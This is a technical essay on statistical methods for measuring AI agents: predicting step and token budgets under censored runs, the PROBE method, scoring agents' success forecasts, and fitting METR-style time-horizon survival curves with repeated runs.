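Agents predict their own token use poorly. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Two of the models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task. No predictor could give one exact number, because token use varies between runs of the same task. Of four runs, the highest used about twice as many tokens as the lowest on average.

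The evaluator can use past runs to fit a model that predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need, then check how often the bound holds. But if the bound was 50 steps and the run was stopped at step 30, nobody knows whether the agent would have finished within 50. Counting every such run as a miss makes the bounds too high, and counting none of them as misses makes the bounds too low.

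### Counting each observed miss more than once

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting solves this problem when the evaluator knows the probability that each run would continue to its bound. If that probability is 0.25, each observed miss counts four times, for itself and for three misses the evaluator did not see.

Suppose 1,000 tasks are a mixture of short and long ones, and the evaluator follows fewer of the long ones because they cost more.

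| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 800 | 200 |
| Misses if the evaluator followed every run | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of following a run to its bound | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Runs followed, on average | 400 | 20 |
| Misses observed, on average | 20 | 6 |
| Weight of each observed miss | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted misses | 40 | 60 |

The true miss rate is 10%, but the rate among the 420 followed runs is 6.2% because few of them are long. The weighted misses add up to 100 in 1,000 tasks, which matches the true rate.

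To see why this works in general, let $m$ be the chance that a run misses its bound and $g$ the chance that the evaluator follows it that far. If the decision to follow is independent of how the run would go, the chance of observing a miss is $gm$. A weight of $1/g$ turns the average back into $m$. The variance for one task is

$$\frac{m}{g}-m^2.$$

With a 10% miss rate, this variance is 0.09 if the evaluator follows every run, 0.39 if $g$ is 0.25 and about 10 if $g$ is 0.01. Over 1,000 tasks, the standard errors are 0.9, 2.0 and 10 percentage points. At $g=0.01$, the estimate depends on about one observed miss, which has a weight of 100.

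Every run also needs some chance of being followed. If the evaluator never followed the long tasks in the example, the estimate would be 4%, and weighting could not account for the 60 missing failures. Similarly, if every run in a log had a limit of 30 steps, we can't use that log to check whether a bound of 50 steps would hold.

### Adjusting the bound after each task

Maor Lotan and colleagues build a method called PROBE around this weighting. Tasks arrive one at a time, and PROBE calculates a bound before each one. It uses a prediction model that gives, for any task, the number of steps that a run should exceed with probability $v$. The obvious choice for a 90% bound is $v=0.1$, but the model may be wrong, and agents and tasks change. An existing method called adaptive conformal inference therefore adjusts $v$ after every task:

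$$v_{i+1}=v_i+\eta\,(0.1-e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if run $i$ missed its bound and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $v$ by $0.9\eta$, which lengthens later bounds. A success within the bound raises it by $0.1\eta$. These movements cancel out when one run in ten is a miss.

If the evaluator doesn't follow a run, $e_i$ is unknown. Replacing it with the weighted value is correct on average, but then every skipped task shortens the later bounds a little, and an occasional observed miss lengthens them a lot. PROBE adds a correction based on $\rho_i$, the prediction model's own estimate of the chance of a miss:

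$$\tilde e_i=\frac{M_i}{g_i}+\rho_i\left(1-\frac{R_i}{g_i}\right).$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if the evaluator was prepared to follow the run to its bound, and $M_i$ is 1 if the evaluator also observed a miss. The table shows the values for $g=0.25$ and $\rho=0.1$.

| What happened | Weighting alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator skipped the task | 0 | 0.1 |
| The agent succeeded within the bound | 0 | −0.3 |
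| The agent missed the bound | 4 | 3.7 |

The correction averages out to zero even when $\rho$ is wrong. If the true chance of a miss is 20% instead of 10%, both columns still average 0.2. The variance falls only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36, when $\rho$ is right. More usefully, a skipped task with $\rho=0.1$ now leaves the bound unchanged. PROBE also writes $v$ as $v_{\max}e^{-a}$ and adjusts $a$ instead, so that $v$ cannot reach zero or exceed $v_{\max}$.

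### Choosing which runs to follow

For each task, PROBE chooses the probability of letting the run continue up to the bound. Otherwise it uses no steps on the run, because stopping halfway would usually use steps without showing whether the bound held. The probabilities have a fixed minimum, and the expected number of steps used so far must stay within the budget. Among the probabilities that meet both conditions, PROBE picks the one that it predicts will leave the smallest shortfall in coverage, the share of tasks for which the bound holds.

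The random choice comes from *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), which predicts how many responses a model will give before its first unsafe one. Its rule is simpler, because it makes the average weight as small as the budget allows. Except for tasks that the evaluator always follows, the best probability of following a task is proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps needed to follow it. If half of the tasks need 20 steps and half need 80, an average budget of 15 steps per task gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and an average weight of 3. Following every task with the same probability of 0.3 would use the same budget but give an average weight of 3.33.

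Maor Lotan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PROBE's average coverage is at least 90% minus a shortfall calculated from the data. This guarantee is loose for streams of realistic length. With 1,000 tasks, a minimum probability of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the part of the shortfall that allows for randomness in the weighted misses is about 25 percentage points alone. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 100,000 tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the method performs.

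### Coverage and width in the experiments

The most detailed results come from logs of the coding agent SWE-agent. Each of ten repetitions used 1,000 tasks and a budget of 15 steps per task. Because the logs contain complete runs, Maor Lotan and colleagues could hide the later steps from the method and then check every bound.

| Method | Coverage, target 90% | Average bound (steps) | Coverage, target 80% | Average bound (steps) |
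|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model without adjustment | 81.7% | 80 | 69.8% | 63 |
| Weighted misses | 84.2% | 85 | 72.4% | 65 |
| Weighted misses plus a penalty for skipped tasks | 97.4% | 258 | 91.3% | 192 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 79.6% | 80 |

PROBE comes close to both targets on a small budget. Following every run to a bound of 113 steps would take more than seven times that budget.

The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. The main baseline adds a penalty of one full miss for every skipped task. If the evaluator follows fewer than 90% of the tasks, this penalty alone pushes the average above the 10% target, so the bounds keep growing however well they perform. The penalty largely explains the baseline's average bound of 258 steps. Without it, the baseline falls short of its target, but this may only be because it adjusts slowly. Maor Lotan and colleagues list a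 setting of 0.0005 for it, apparently the step size. With that step size, a true miss rate of 18% would lower $v$ by only about 0.04 over the whole stream.

The experiment's "time" is the number of entries in the log, whether or not the agent fixed the bug, so it also doesn't measure time to success. The second experiment, on searches of medical literature, runs no agent and uses the number of relevant documents for each query as a stand-in for the number of search steps. Only the third measures time to success. A helper model exchanges messages with a target model for up to 200 turns, until a program confirms that the response follows all the instructions. Maor Lotan and colleagues report better coverage and shorter bounds than the penalised baseline in all three settings. None of the experiments starts with runs that users have already stopped, which is the situation PROBE is meant for.

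Coverage of 90% is also only an average over tasks. Bounds that always hold on three quarters of the tasks and hold 60% of the time on the rest would meet the target, but would be of little use to someone whose tasks are all of the second kind. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in systems whose own decisions determine which outcomes they later observe. Standard adaptive methods can have the right coverage on average but be wrong about the outcomes of actions that the system rarely takes. The paper's remedy is the same weighting, which also requires known probabilities that are never zero.

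### Randomised budgets in an ordinary evaluation

An evaluator can randomly choose which runs to continue without using the rest of PROBE. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs with a one-hour limit, and 500 succeed and 500 are still going. The evaluator wants to know the success rate at four hours but can't continue all 500. Continuing each with probability 0.25 gives about 125 longer runs. If 30 of those succeed, each counts as four successes, for a total of 120, and the estimated success rate at four hours is 62%. The random selection adds a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

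The main advantage of assigning limits at random is that censoring is independent by construction, as it was with the random cut-offs that Krüger and colleagues gave their SAT solver. The evaluator has to record the probability of each limit before the draw, and the agent must not learn which limit it has.

The probability may depend on what is known about the task, such as its expected length. Davidov and colleagues don't let it depend on the model's responses, because their weights assume that it doesn't. An evaluator who wants to stop most hopeless-looking runs early can calculate the weights differently. At each checkpoint, the run continues with a recorded probability, perhaps 0.2 if it looks hopeless and 1 if it doesn't. Its weight is one divided by the product of its probabilities up to that point. This doesn't work if the monitor stops every hopeless-looking run, because none are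 left to weight.

### Scoring a forecast when the outcome is missing

An agent can also revise its prediction as it works by stating after each step how likely it is to eventually succeed. Raghu and colleagues score these forecasts with rules that give the highest expected score when the forecast equals the true chance of success. One is the log score, which is $\ln F$ if the agent succeeds and $\ln(1-F)$ if it fails, where $F$ is the forecast. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. A run's score is a weighted average of the scores at each step, with more weight on early steps in the main analysis.

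When the step limit cuts a run off, the outcome is missing. The exact censored score uses $q_Z$, the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from where it stopped:

$$q_Z\ln F+(1-q_Z)\ln(1-F).$$

The evaluator can estimate $q_Z$ by resuming the run several times, as Raghu and colleagues did on HotpotQA. When resuming runs costs too much, they set $q_Z$ to zero, which treats every cut-off run as a failure.

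This shortcut changes which forecast gets the best score. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding eventually but only a 40% chance of succeeding before the limit. The exact score is highest for a forecast of 60%, while the shortcut gives its highest score to a forecast of 40%. Raghu and colleagues prove this in general and regard the shortcut as an approximation. But the shortcut is exactly right if the evaluator wants forecasts of success before the limit, as long as the agent is told to forecast that.

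The shortcut gives better scores to low forecasts on cut-off runs. On 87 of these runs from HotpotQA, the agent's stated confidence scored −1.93 with the shortcut and −1.29 with the exact score, because the agent was usually very confident. After Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts to match observed success rates, the shortcut gave the higher score, −0.47 compared with −0.57. Recalibrated stated confidence ranked third among five kinds of forecast with the shortcut and first with the exact score, but its lead was only 0.02, which is too small to mean much with 87 runs.

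On WebShop, Raghu and colleagues scored the recalibrated stated confidence in two ways. The average score was −0.816 on the 163 completed runs alone and −0.657 when they used the shortcut to include the 145 runs that had reached the step limit. They present this rise of 0.159 as a change in the verdict, but the score of a forecast that was the same for every run rose by 0.162.

The rise therefore has little to do with how well the agent judges its own progress. The recalibrated forecasts averaged 38%, which is the success rate if every cut-off run counts as a failure. But the published scores imply that about 72% of the completed runs succeeded, so forecasts of around 38% were bound to score poorly on those runs alone. A constant forecast of 72% would have scored −0.59 on the completed runs.

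The score for forecasts based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote fell from −2.53 to −4.59. This was the only forecaster whose forecasts averaged above 50%, and it was already far behind the others. The agent's stated confidence scored slightly better than the constant forecast under both methods, except with weights that heavily favour the first few steps, where a lead of 0.008 became a deficit of 0.003. So the choice of method greatly changed the scores on WebShop but gave almost no reason to prefer a different forecaster.

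### When the agent can never succeed

A 90% bound may not exist. If an agent can never do 20% of the tasks, no finite number of steps is enough for more than 80% of them. In Bai and colleagues' data, all eight models failed the same 100 of the 500 tasks. Some of these may be solvable with more attempts, but Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on them than on the tasks that every model solved.

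PROBE would respond to such tasks by lengthening its bounds after the misses, so each run would take more steps to follow. With a budget of 15 steps per task and a minimum probability of 0.1, it can't keep its average bound above 150 steps. When the budget no longer covers the minimum probability, PROBE stops and reports the conflict. The experiment with coding agents avoids this problem because every log has a finite length, and Maor Lotan and colleagues removed the runs with more than 300 entries.

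The evaluator could more usefully give the chance of success within the longest run the user can afford, and add a 90% bound only for tasks where that chance is at least 90%. If the user mainly wants to plan spending, the evaluator can predict when the run will end for any reason, which is close to what the coding experiment measured. Davidov and colleagues avoid the difficulty by calculating *lower* bounds. A prediction that a model will give at least 50 safe responses before an unsafe one is still correct if the model never gives an unsafe one.

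Forecasts of success work well for impossible tasks because the correct forecast is zero. The exact score and the shortcut are identical for these tasks. An agent that forecasts a 5% chance of success throughout such a run gets a log score of −0.05, compared with −2.3 if it forecasts 90%.

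## Reading success against task length as a survival curve

METR's time horizon measures time by how long tasks take humans, and the event is the model's failure. METR fits a curve of each model's chance of success against task length, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

METR sets out the formula in a note of March 2026 on its modelling choices. With $H$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the slope, the chance of success at a task of length $t$, and the horizon at any other success rate $p$, are

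$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},\qquad t_p=H\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$, which is a standard survival function called the log-logistic. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of $H$ and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of $H$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the curve shallower and moves both horizons further below $H$.

Each run shows only whether the notional failure time lies above or below the length of the task. Statisticians call such records current status data. Studies of tumours in laboratory animals often produce them, because a researcher who dissects an animal learns whether it has a tumour but not when the tumour began. Each run contributes $S(t)$ to the likelihood if it succeeded and $1-S(t)$ if it failed, so the likelihood of all the runs is

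$$\prod_i S(t_i)^{y_i}\,[1-S(t_i)]^{1-y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is also the likelihood of a yes-or-no regression. METR's logistic regression and a maximum-likelihood fit of a log-logistic survival curve are therefore the same calculation. METR's only addition is a set of weights that stop large families of similar tasks from dominating. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

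The Kaplan–Meier estimator doesn't work on such data because it requires the times of failures. Its counterpart here is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never rises.

Reading the curve as a survival function also gives it a hazard, which for the log-logistic is $\beta\,[1-S(t)]/t$. This hazard falls throughout if $\beta$ is 1 or less and rises before falling if $\beta$ is larger, so METR's standard fit never gives a constant hazard.

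### The half-life proposal

Under Ord's proposal of 2025 the hazard is constant, and the curve needs only one number:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/H},\qquad t_p=H\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. The hazard would be constant if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

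The evidence was modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that an exponential curve implies. Ord also drew exponential curves through METR's success rates for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. Ord did not test the fits formally and said that someone should.

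The 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 212 and 213 days. This was a third argument for a constant hazard, because the doubling times would match if the hazard halved every seven months. But they would also match for any curve that keeps its shape while its scale grows, such as a log-logistic curve with a fixed slope, so the match doesn't favour a constant hazard in particular.

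Later AI models fit the constant-hazard proposal much less well. METR's March 2026 figures imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. The version of METR's statistical model that predicts best gives a 50% horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes, a ratio of 0.19, which is still well below 0.32.

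### A hazard that can fall

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. The reason was a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted the next simplest survival curve, the Weibull:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/H)^{\kappa}},\qquad t_p=H\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/\kappa}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, this is the half-life model. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. They ran from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, and Ord describes them as clustered around 0.6. Newer models had a lower hazard than older ones at every length, but a similar $\kappa$.

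A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one, because the exponential is a special case of it. Ord says that a better fit alone would therefore not have been decisive, and that the convincing result was a $\kappa$ significantly below 1 for every model. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models attempted the same tasks and METR used the same human times for all of them. If some of the short tasks are unusually hard for AI, or some of the long ones unusually easy, every model's $\kappa$ will come out too low. Errors in the human times also flatten the curves. Even a correct $\kappa$ describes how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones, which may differ from how risk changes within a task.

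For people, $\kappa$ was about 0.37. At the same horizon, a lower $\kappa$ means more success on long tasks and less on short ones, so it is neither better nor worse overall. If a person with a $\kappa$ of 0.37 and an agent with a $\kappa$ of 0.6 both had a 4-hour horizon, the person would succeed at 20% of 40-hour tasks and 91% of one-minute tasks, and the agent at 6% and 97%. The human figure probably doesn't mean much. As Ord had already pointed out in 2025, a curve that pools people of different ability falls more slowly than any one person's curve, and METR's contractors sometimes gave up for reasons unrelated to the task.

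The estimates for single models are noisy too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected a low, human-like $\kappa$. The estimate was close to the other models', which Ord found puzzling.

### One midpoint, three tails

According to Ord, the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. The choice between them hardly matters near the 50% horizon, but it matters a great deal at the high success rates that reliable work requires. The table shows three curves with the same 4-hour horizon. The Weibull curve has $\kappa=0.6$, and the log-logistic has $\beta = 2\kappa\ln 2 \approx 0.83$, which gives it the same slope as the Weibull at the midpoint.

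| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 hours | 30 hours | 56 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 99.9% | 21 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

At 80% success, the Weibull and log-logistic horizons are nine minutes apart. At 99%, the longer horizon is nearly five times the shorter, and at 99.9% it is 13 times the shorter. The constant-hazard model, in which success decays exponentially with task length, predicts the highest success rate of the three models on short tasks and the lowest on long ones.

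The size of the gap also depends on how the analyst matches the curves. Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one, but while the curves in the table have the same slope at the midpoint, fitted curves need not. METR's fits for Claude Opus 4.6 imply 99% horizons of about 8 seconds for the Weibull and 19 seconds for the log-logistic, a factor of only 2.4. Both fits would mean that an agent able to do half of all 12-hour tasks can't do half-minute tasks with 99% reliability. This result is due more to extrapolating a two-parameter curve so far than to the agent itself.

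Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before considering any data, but concludes more broadly that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This seems right, and better curve-fitting won't remove the uncertainty.

### Why more runs won't settle it

In the example, the Weibull curve predicts a 97.4% success rate on one-minute tasks, and the log-logistic curve predicts 99.0%. Even if we knew the midpoint and slope exactly, we would need results from about 430 independent one-minute tasks for this difference to reach two standard errors. At 16 hours the predictions are 20% and 24%, and separating them would take nearly 500 tasks of that length. METR's suite has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to about 30 hours. Repeated runs of the same task add little, because they tend to have the same outcome.

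METR has declined to publish 99% horizons for related reasons. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, it estimated that they would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task that an agent fails in real use. So many are needed because an agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score would barely rule out a rate below 99%.

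The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% are broken or unfair, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR says on its results page that the tasks would also need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is a reasonable guess about how fast those horizons grow, but it doesn't help determine how long they are, and the curves in the table give different lengths.

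### Getting better at easy tasks can shorten the horizon

The choice of curve also affects the 50% horizon when an agent can complete nearly every task in the suite. In its March note, METR reanalysed Claude Opus 4.6's results, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

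A better record on very short tasks can lower the horizon because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures where it predicts 50%, so a few failures on trivial tasks can make the fitted slope shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and can make the agent look better at day-long tasks.

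METR tried about a dozen alternatives. One multiplies all predicted success rates by 0.995, which caps them at 99.5%. Others use a Weibull curve, a single slope for all models, isotonic regression or flexible curves with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models vary less. The alternatives mostly lower the 50% horizon of recent models and raise their 80% horizon.

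To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the agent's results on it. The single-slope logistic did best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. The Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did almost as well. This confirms that the data aren't enough to identify a single best curve, though the comparison mainly tests the middle of the range of task lengths, where most of the tasks are.

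Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a penalty that made every slope too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks in the suite matters more than any of this. When METR used only its private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench, which has five tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed curve rather than on observed performance.

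METR is least sure about random errors in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are therefore more likely than others to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the standard 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out corrections from 0% to 60%.

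The correction also brought the methods' estimates closer together. The standard logistic, the single-slope version and the Weibull gave between about 8 and 12 hours before it, and between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. Part of the apparent disagreement between curves may therefore come from a shared problem with the human times. Selection bias in those times has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler also found that allowing for uncertainty in the times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

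### A typical task and a random one

"An 80% chance of success at one-hour tasks" can refer to a one-hour task picked at random or to a typical one. Suppose that four fifths of one-hour tasks are ordinary and an agent solves each of them 95% of the time, while the rest are unusually hard for AI and it solves each of them only 20% of the time. Its chance of solving a randomly picked one-hour task is 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour under the first reading. Its chance of solving a typical one-hour task is 95%, so its 80% horizon under the second reading would be longer than an hour.

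METR's curve is closer to the first meaning because it pools all the tasks of a given length. That meaning is the right one for someone who knows only how long a task would take a person. Agents can be expected to do better than the curve predicts on ordinary tasks and worse on awkward ones.

Real tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that a second attempt at a failed task has a 50% chance of success.

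Variation of this kind matters most at high success rates. An agent that always fails the same 2% of one-minute tasks cannot have a 99% horizon of a minute or more, even if it always succeeds on the other 98%.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drop the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fit

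$$\log\frac{S_j(t)}{1-S_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$ and $f$ is a flexible curve that never falls. METR had already tried flexible curves, but with a separate one for each model, and they did not beat the single-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian use one $f$ for all models, so every result helps to determine its shape.

Their second version also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, scattered around $f$, and allows runs at the same task to be correlated. If all runs were independent, the single-slope logistic would predict that about 60% of model-task pairs have either all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

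The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are on average barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

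In a survival curve, a flat stretch means the hazard is close to zero there. Exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves can't have that shape, because their hazards can't fall almost to zero at 2 minutes and rise again at 30. It is more likely that the half-hour tasks in METR's suite happen to suit AI, or that the two-minute ones happen not to, than that agents stop making mistakes between the second and the thirtieth minute of a task. The hazard per human-minute depends partly on how METR chose its tasks, and so does a fitted $\kappa$.

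Nguyen and Fithian tested predictions on task families they had left out of the fit. Both of their versions beat the single-slope logistic under all twelve combinations of four scoring rules and three task weightings. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly the same results, so the new analysis changes the estimated horizons of older models more than those of recent ones.

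They also found that, after rescaling, the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their second version match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's number may therefore be a good measure of a model's overall ability, even where it is a poor estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

### Horizons longer than the tasks

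In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, then a leading model, at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. An agent that succeeds at most of the longest tasks gives almost no information about where its curve falls to 50%, just as the median survival time can't be estimated from a trial in which nearly every patient survives.

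The remedy is to add longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

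Adding longer tasks to the suite will move the point at which extrapolation begins, but it may also change the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the present range. A flat stretch, for example among week-long tasks, would let horizons jump from days to weeks after a small improvement in the models, while a steep stretch would make progress appear to stall. A fit that assumes a straight line would hide either pattern, so they recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever METR extends the suite.

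## Using repeated runs to tell changing risk from differences between tasks

Ord concluded from the Weibull fits to METR's data that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao argued in November 2026 that the data can't support this conclusion. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can show the same decline even if the risk on each task is constant, just as a pool of runs can seem to get safer because the risky ones fail first. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 half-life paper.

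Suppose every task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ varies across tasks with an exponential distribution whose mean is $1/H$. The agent's average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,H e^{-\lambda H}\,d\lambda=\frac{H}{H+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/H}.$$

This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope $\beta$ of 1 and a 50% horizon of $H$. Its hazard falls with task length, even though no individual task's hazard does, because most of the long tasks the agent completes have a small $\lambda$. On those tasks, another minute adds little risk.

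Zhao shows that other distributions of $\lambda$ give the log-logistic curve for any $\beta$ up to 1. The curve has a $\beta$ of at most 1 if and only if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 easily meets this condition, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If $\beta$ is above 1, the hazard rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can produce.

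Zhao credits the idea to a 1979 paper by the demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard on how differences in individual frailty affect mortality, and to a 1985 paper by Vaupel and Yashin on what they called "heterogeneity's ruses". Economists describe the same problem as distinguishing true from spurious duration dependence.

### Why a better curve won't help

To allow for hazards that change within a task, Zhao gives a task of length $t$ the success probability

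$$p=e^{-Z(t/s)^a}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $Z$ is the task's frailty, an unobserved multiplier that is large for tasks that are hard for their length. The shape $a$ is the same for all tasks. The hazard within a task is constant if $a = 1$, rises if $a > 1$ and falls if $a < 1$. The model assumes that $Z$ has the same distribution at every task length.

If $Z$ has the right distribution, a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any $a$ of at least $\beta$, and a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from any $a$ of at least $\kappa$. A fitted curve with $\beta=0.8$ is therefore compatible with hazards that fall ($a=0.8$), stay constant ($a=1$) or rise ($a=2$) within every task. More tasks would make the estimate of $\beta$ more precise, but $\beta$ would still be only a lower limit for $a$. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet a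 Weibull fit across tasks gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53. That is lower than the estimates that persuaded Ord, which ran from about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models.

### What a second run adds

Now let the agent attempt each task twice. If the two runs are independent given the task, both succeed with probability

$$p^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^a}=e^{-Z\left(2^{1/a}\,t/s\right)^a}.$$

This equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task with the same frailty that is $2^{1/a}$ times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

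$$\Pr(\text{both runs succeed at length }t)=S\!\left(2^{1/a}\,t\right).$$

The curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by $1/a$ doublings of task length. An evaluator who measures both curves can calculate $a$ from the shift without knowing how frailty varies. The table shows the results at the 50% horizon for $\beta=0.8$.

| Shape within a task | Shift (doublings) | Both runs succeed | Only one succeeds | Both fail |
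|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.8$, falling hazard | 1.25 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| $a=1$, constant hazard | 1 | 36.5% | 27.0% | 36.5% |
| $a=2$, rising hazard | 0.5 | 43.1% | 13.8% | 43.1% |

Agreement between runs is a sign of rising risk. If two runs of the same task usually have the same result, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty. If the hazard within each task were constant, such large differences would make the curve across tasks very flat. When the observed curve is steeper than that, rising hazards within tasks can explain why.

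The three cases are hard to tell apart with few tasks. Even if we knew the single-run curve exactly, separating 36.5% from 43.1% by two standard errors would take about 210 tasks at the 50% horizon, each attempted twice.

Zhao also proves a version that doesn't assume the power $a$. Squaring a task's success probability doubles its cumulative hazard. If the average hazard per minute never increases with length, doubling the length at most doubles the cumulative hazard, so the shift must be at least one doubling everywhere. A shift of less than one doubling is therefore evidence against an average hazard that is constant or falling, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout a task.

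### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao used two sets of individual run results published by METR to estimate $1/a$ for each model with enough repeated runs. The two sets share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole task families. Frontier models here are those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
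|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Runs | 41,629 | 24,008 |
| Models with enough repeated runs | 33 | 20 |
| Frontier models | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier intervals wholly below one, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| The same, pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| The same, only tasks timed on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

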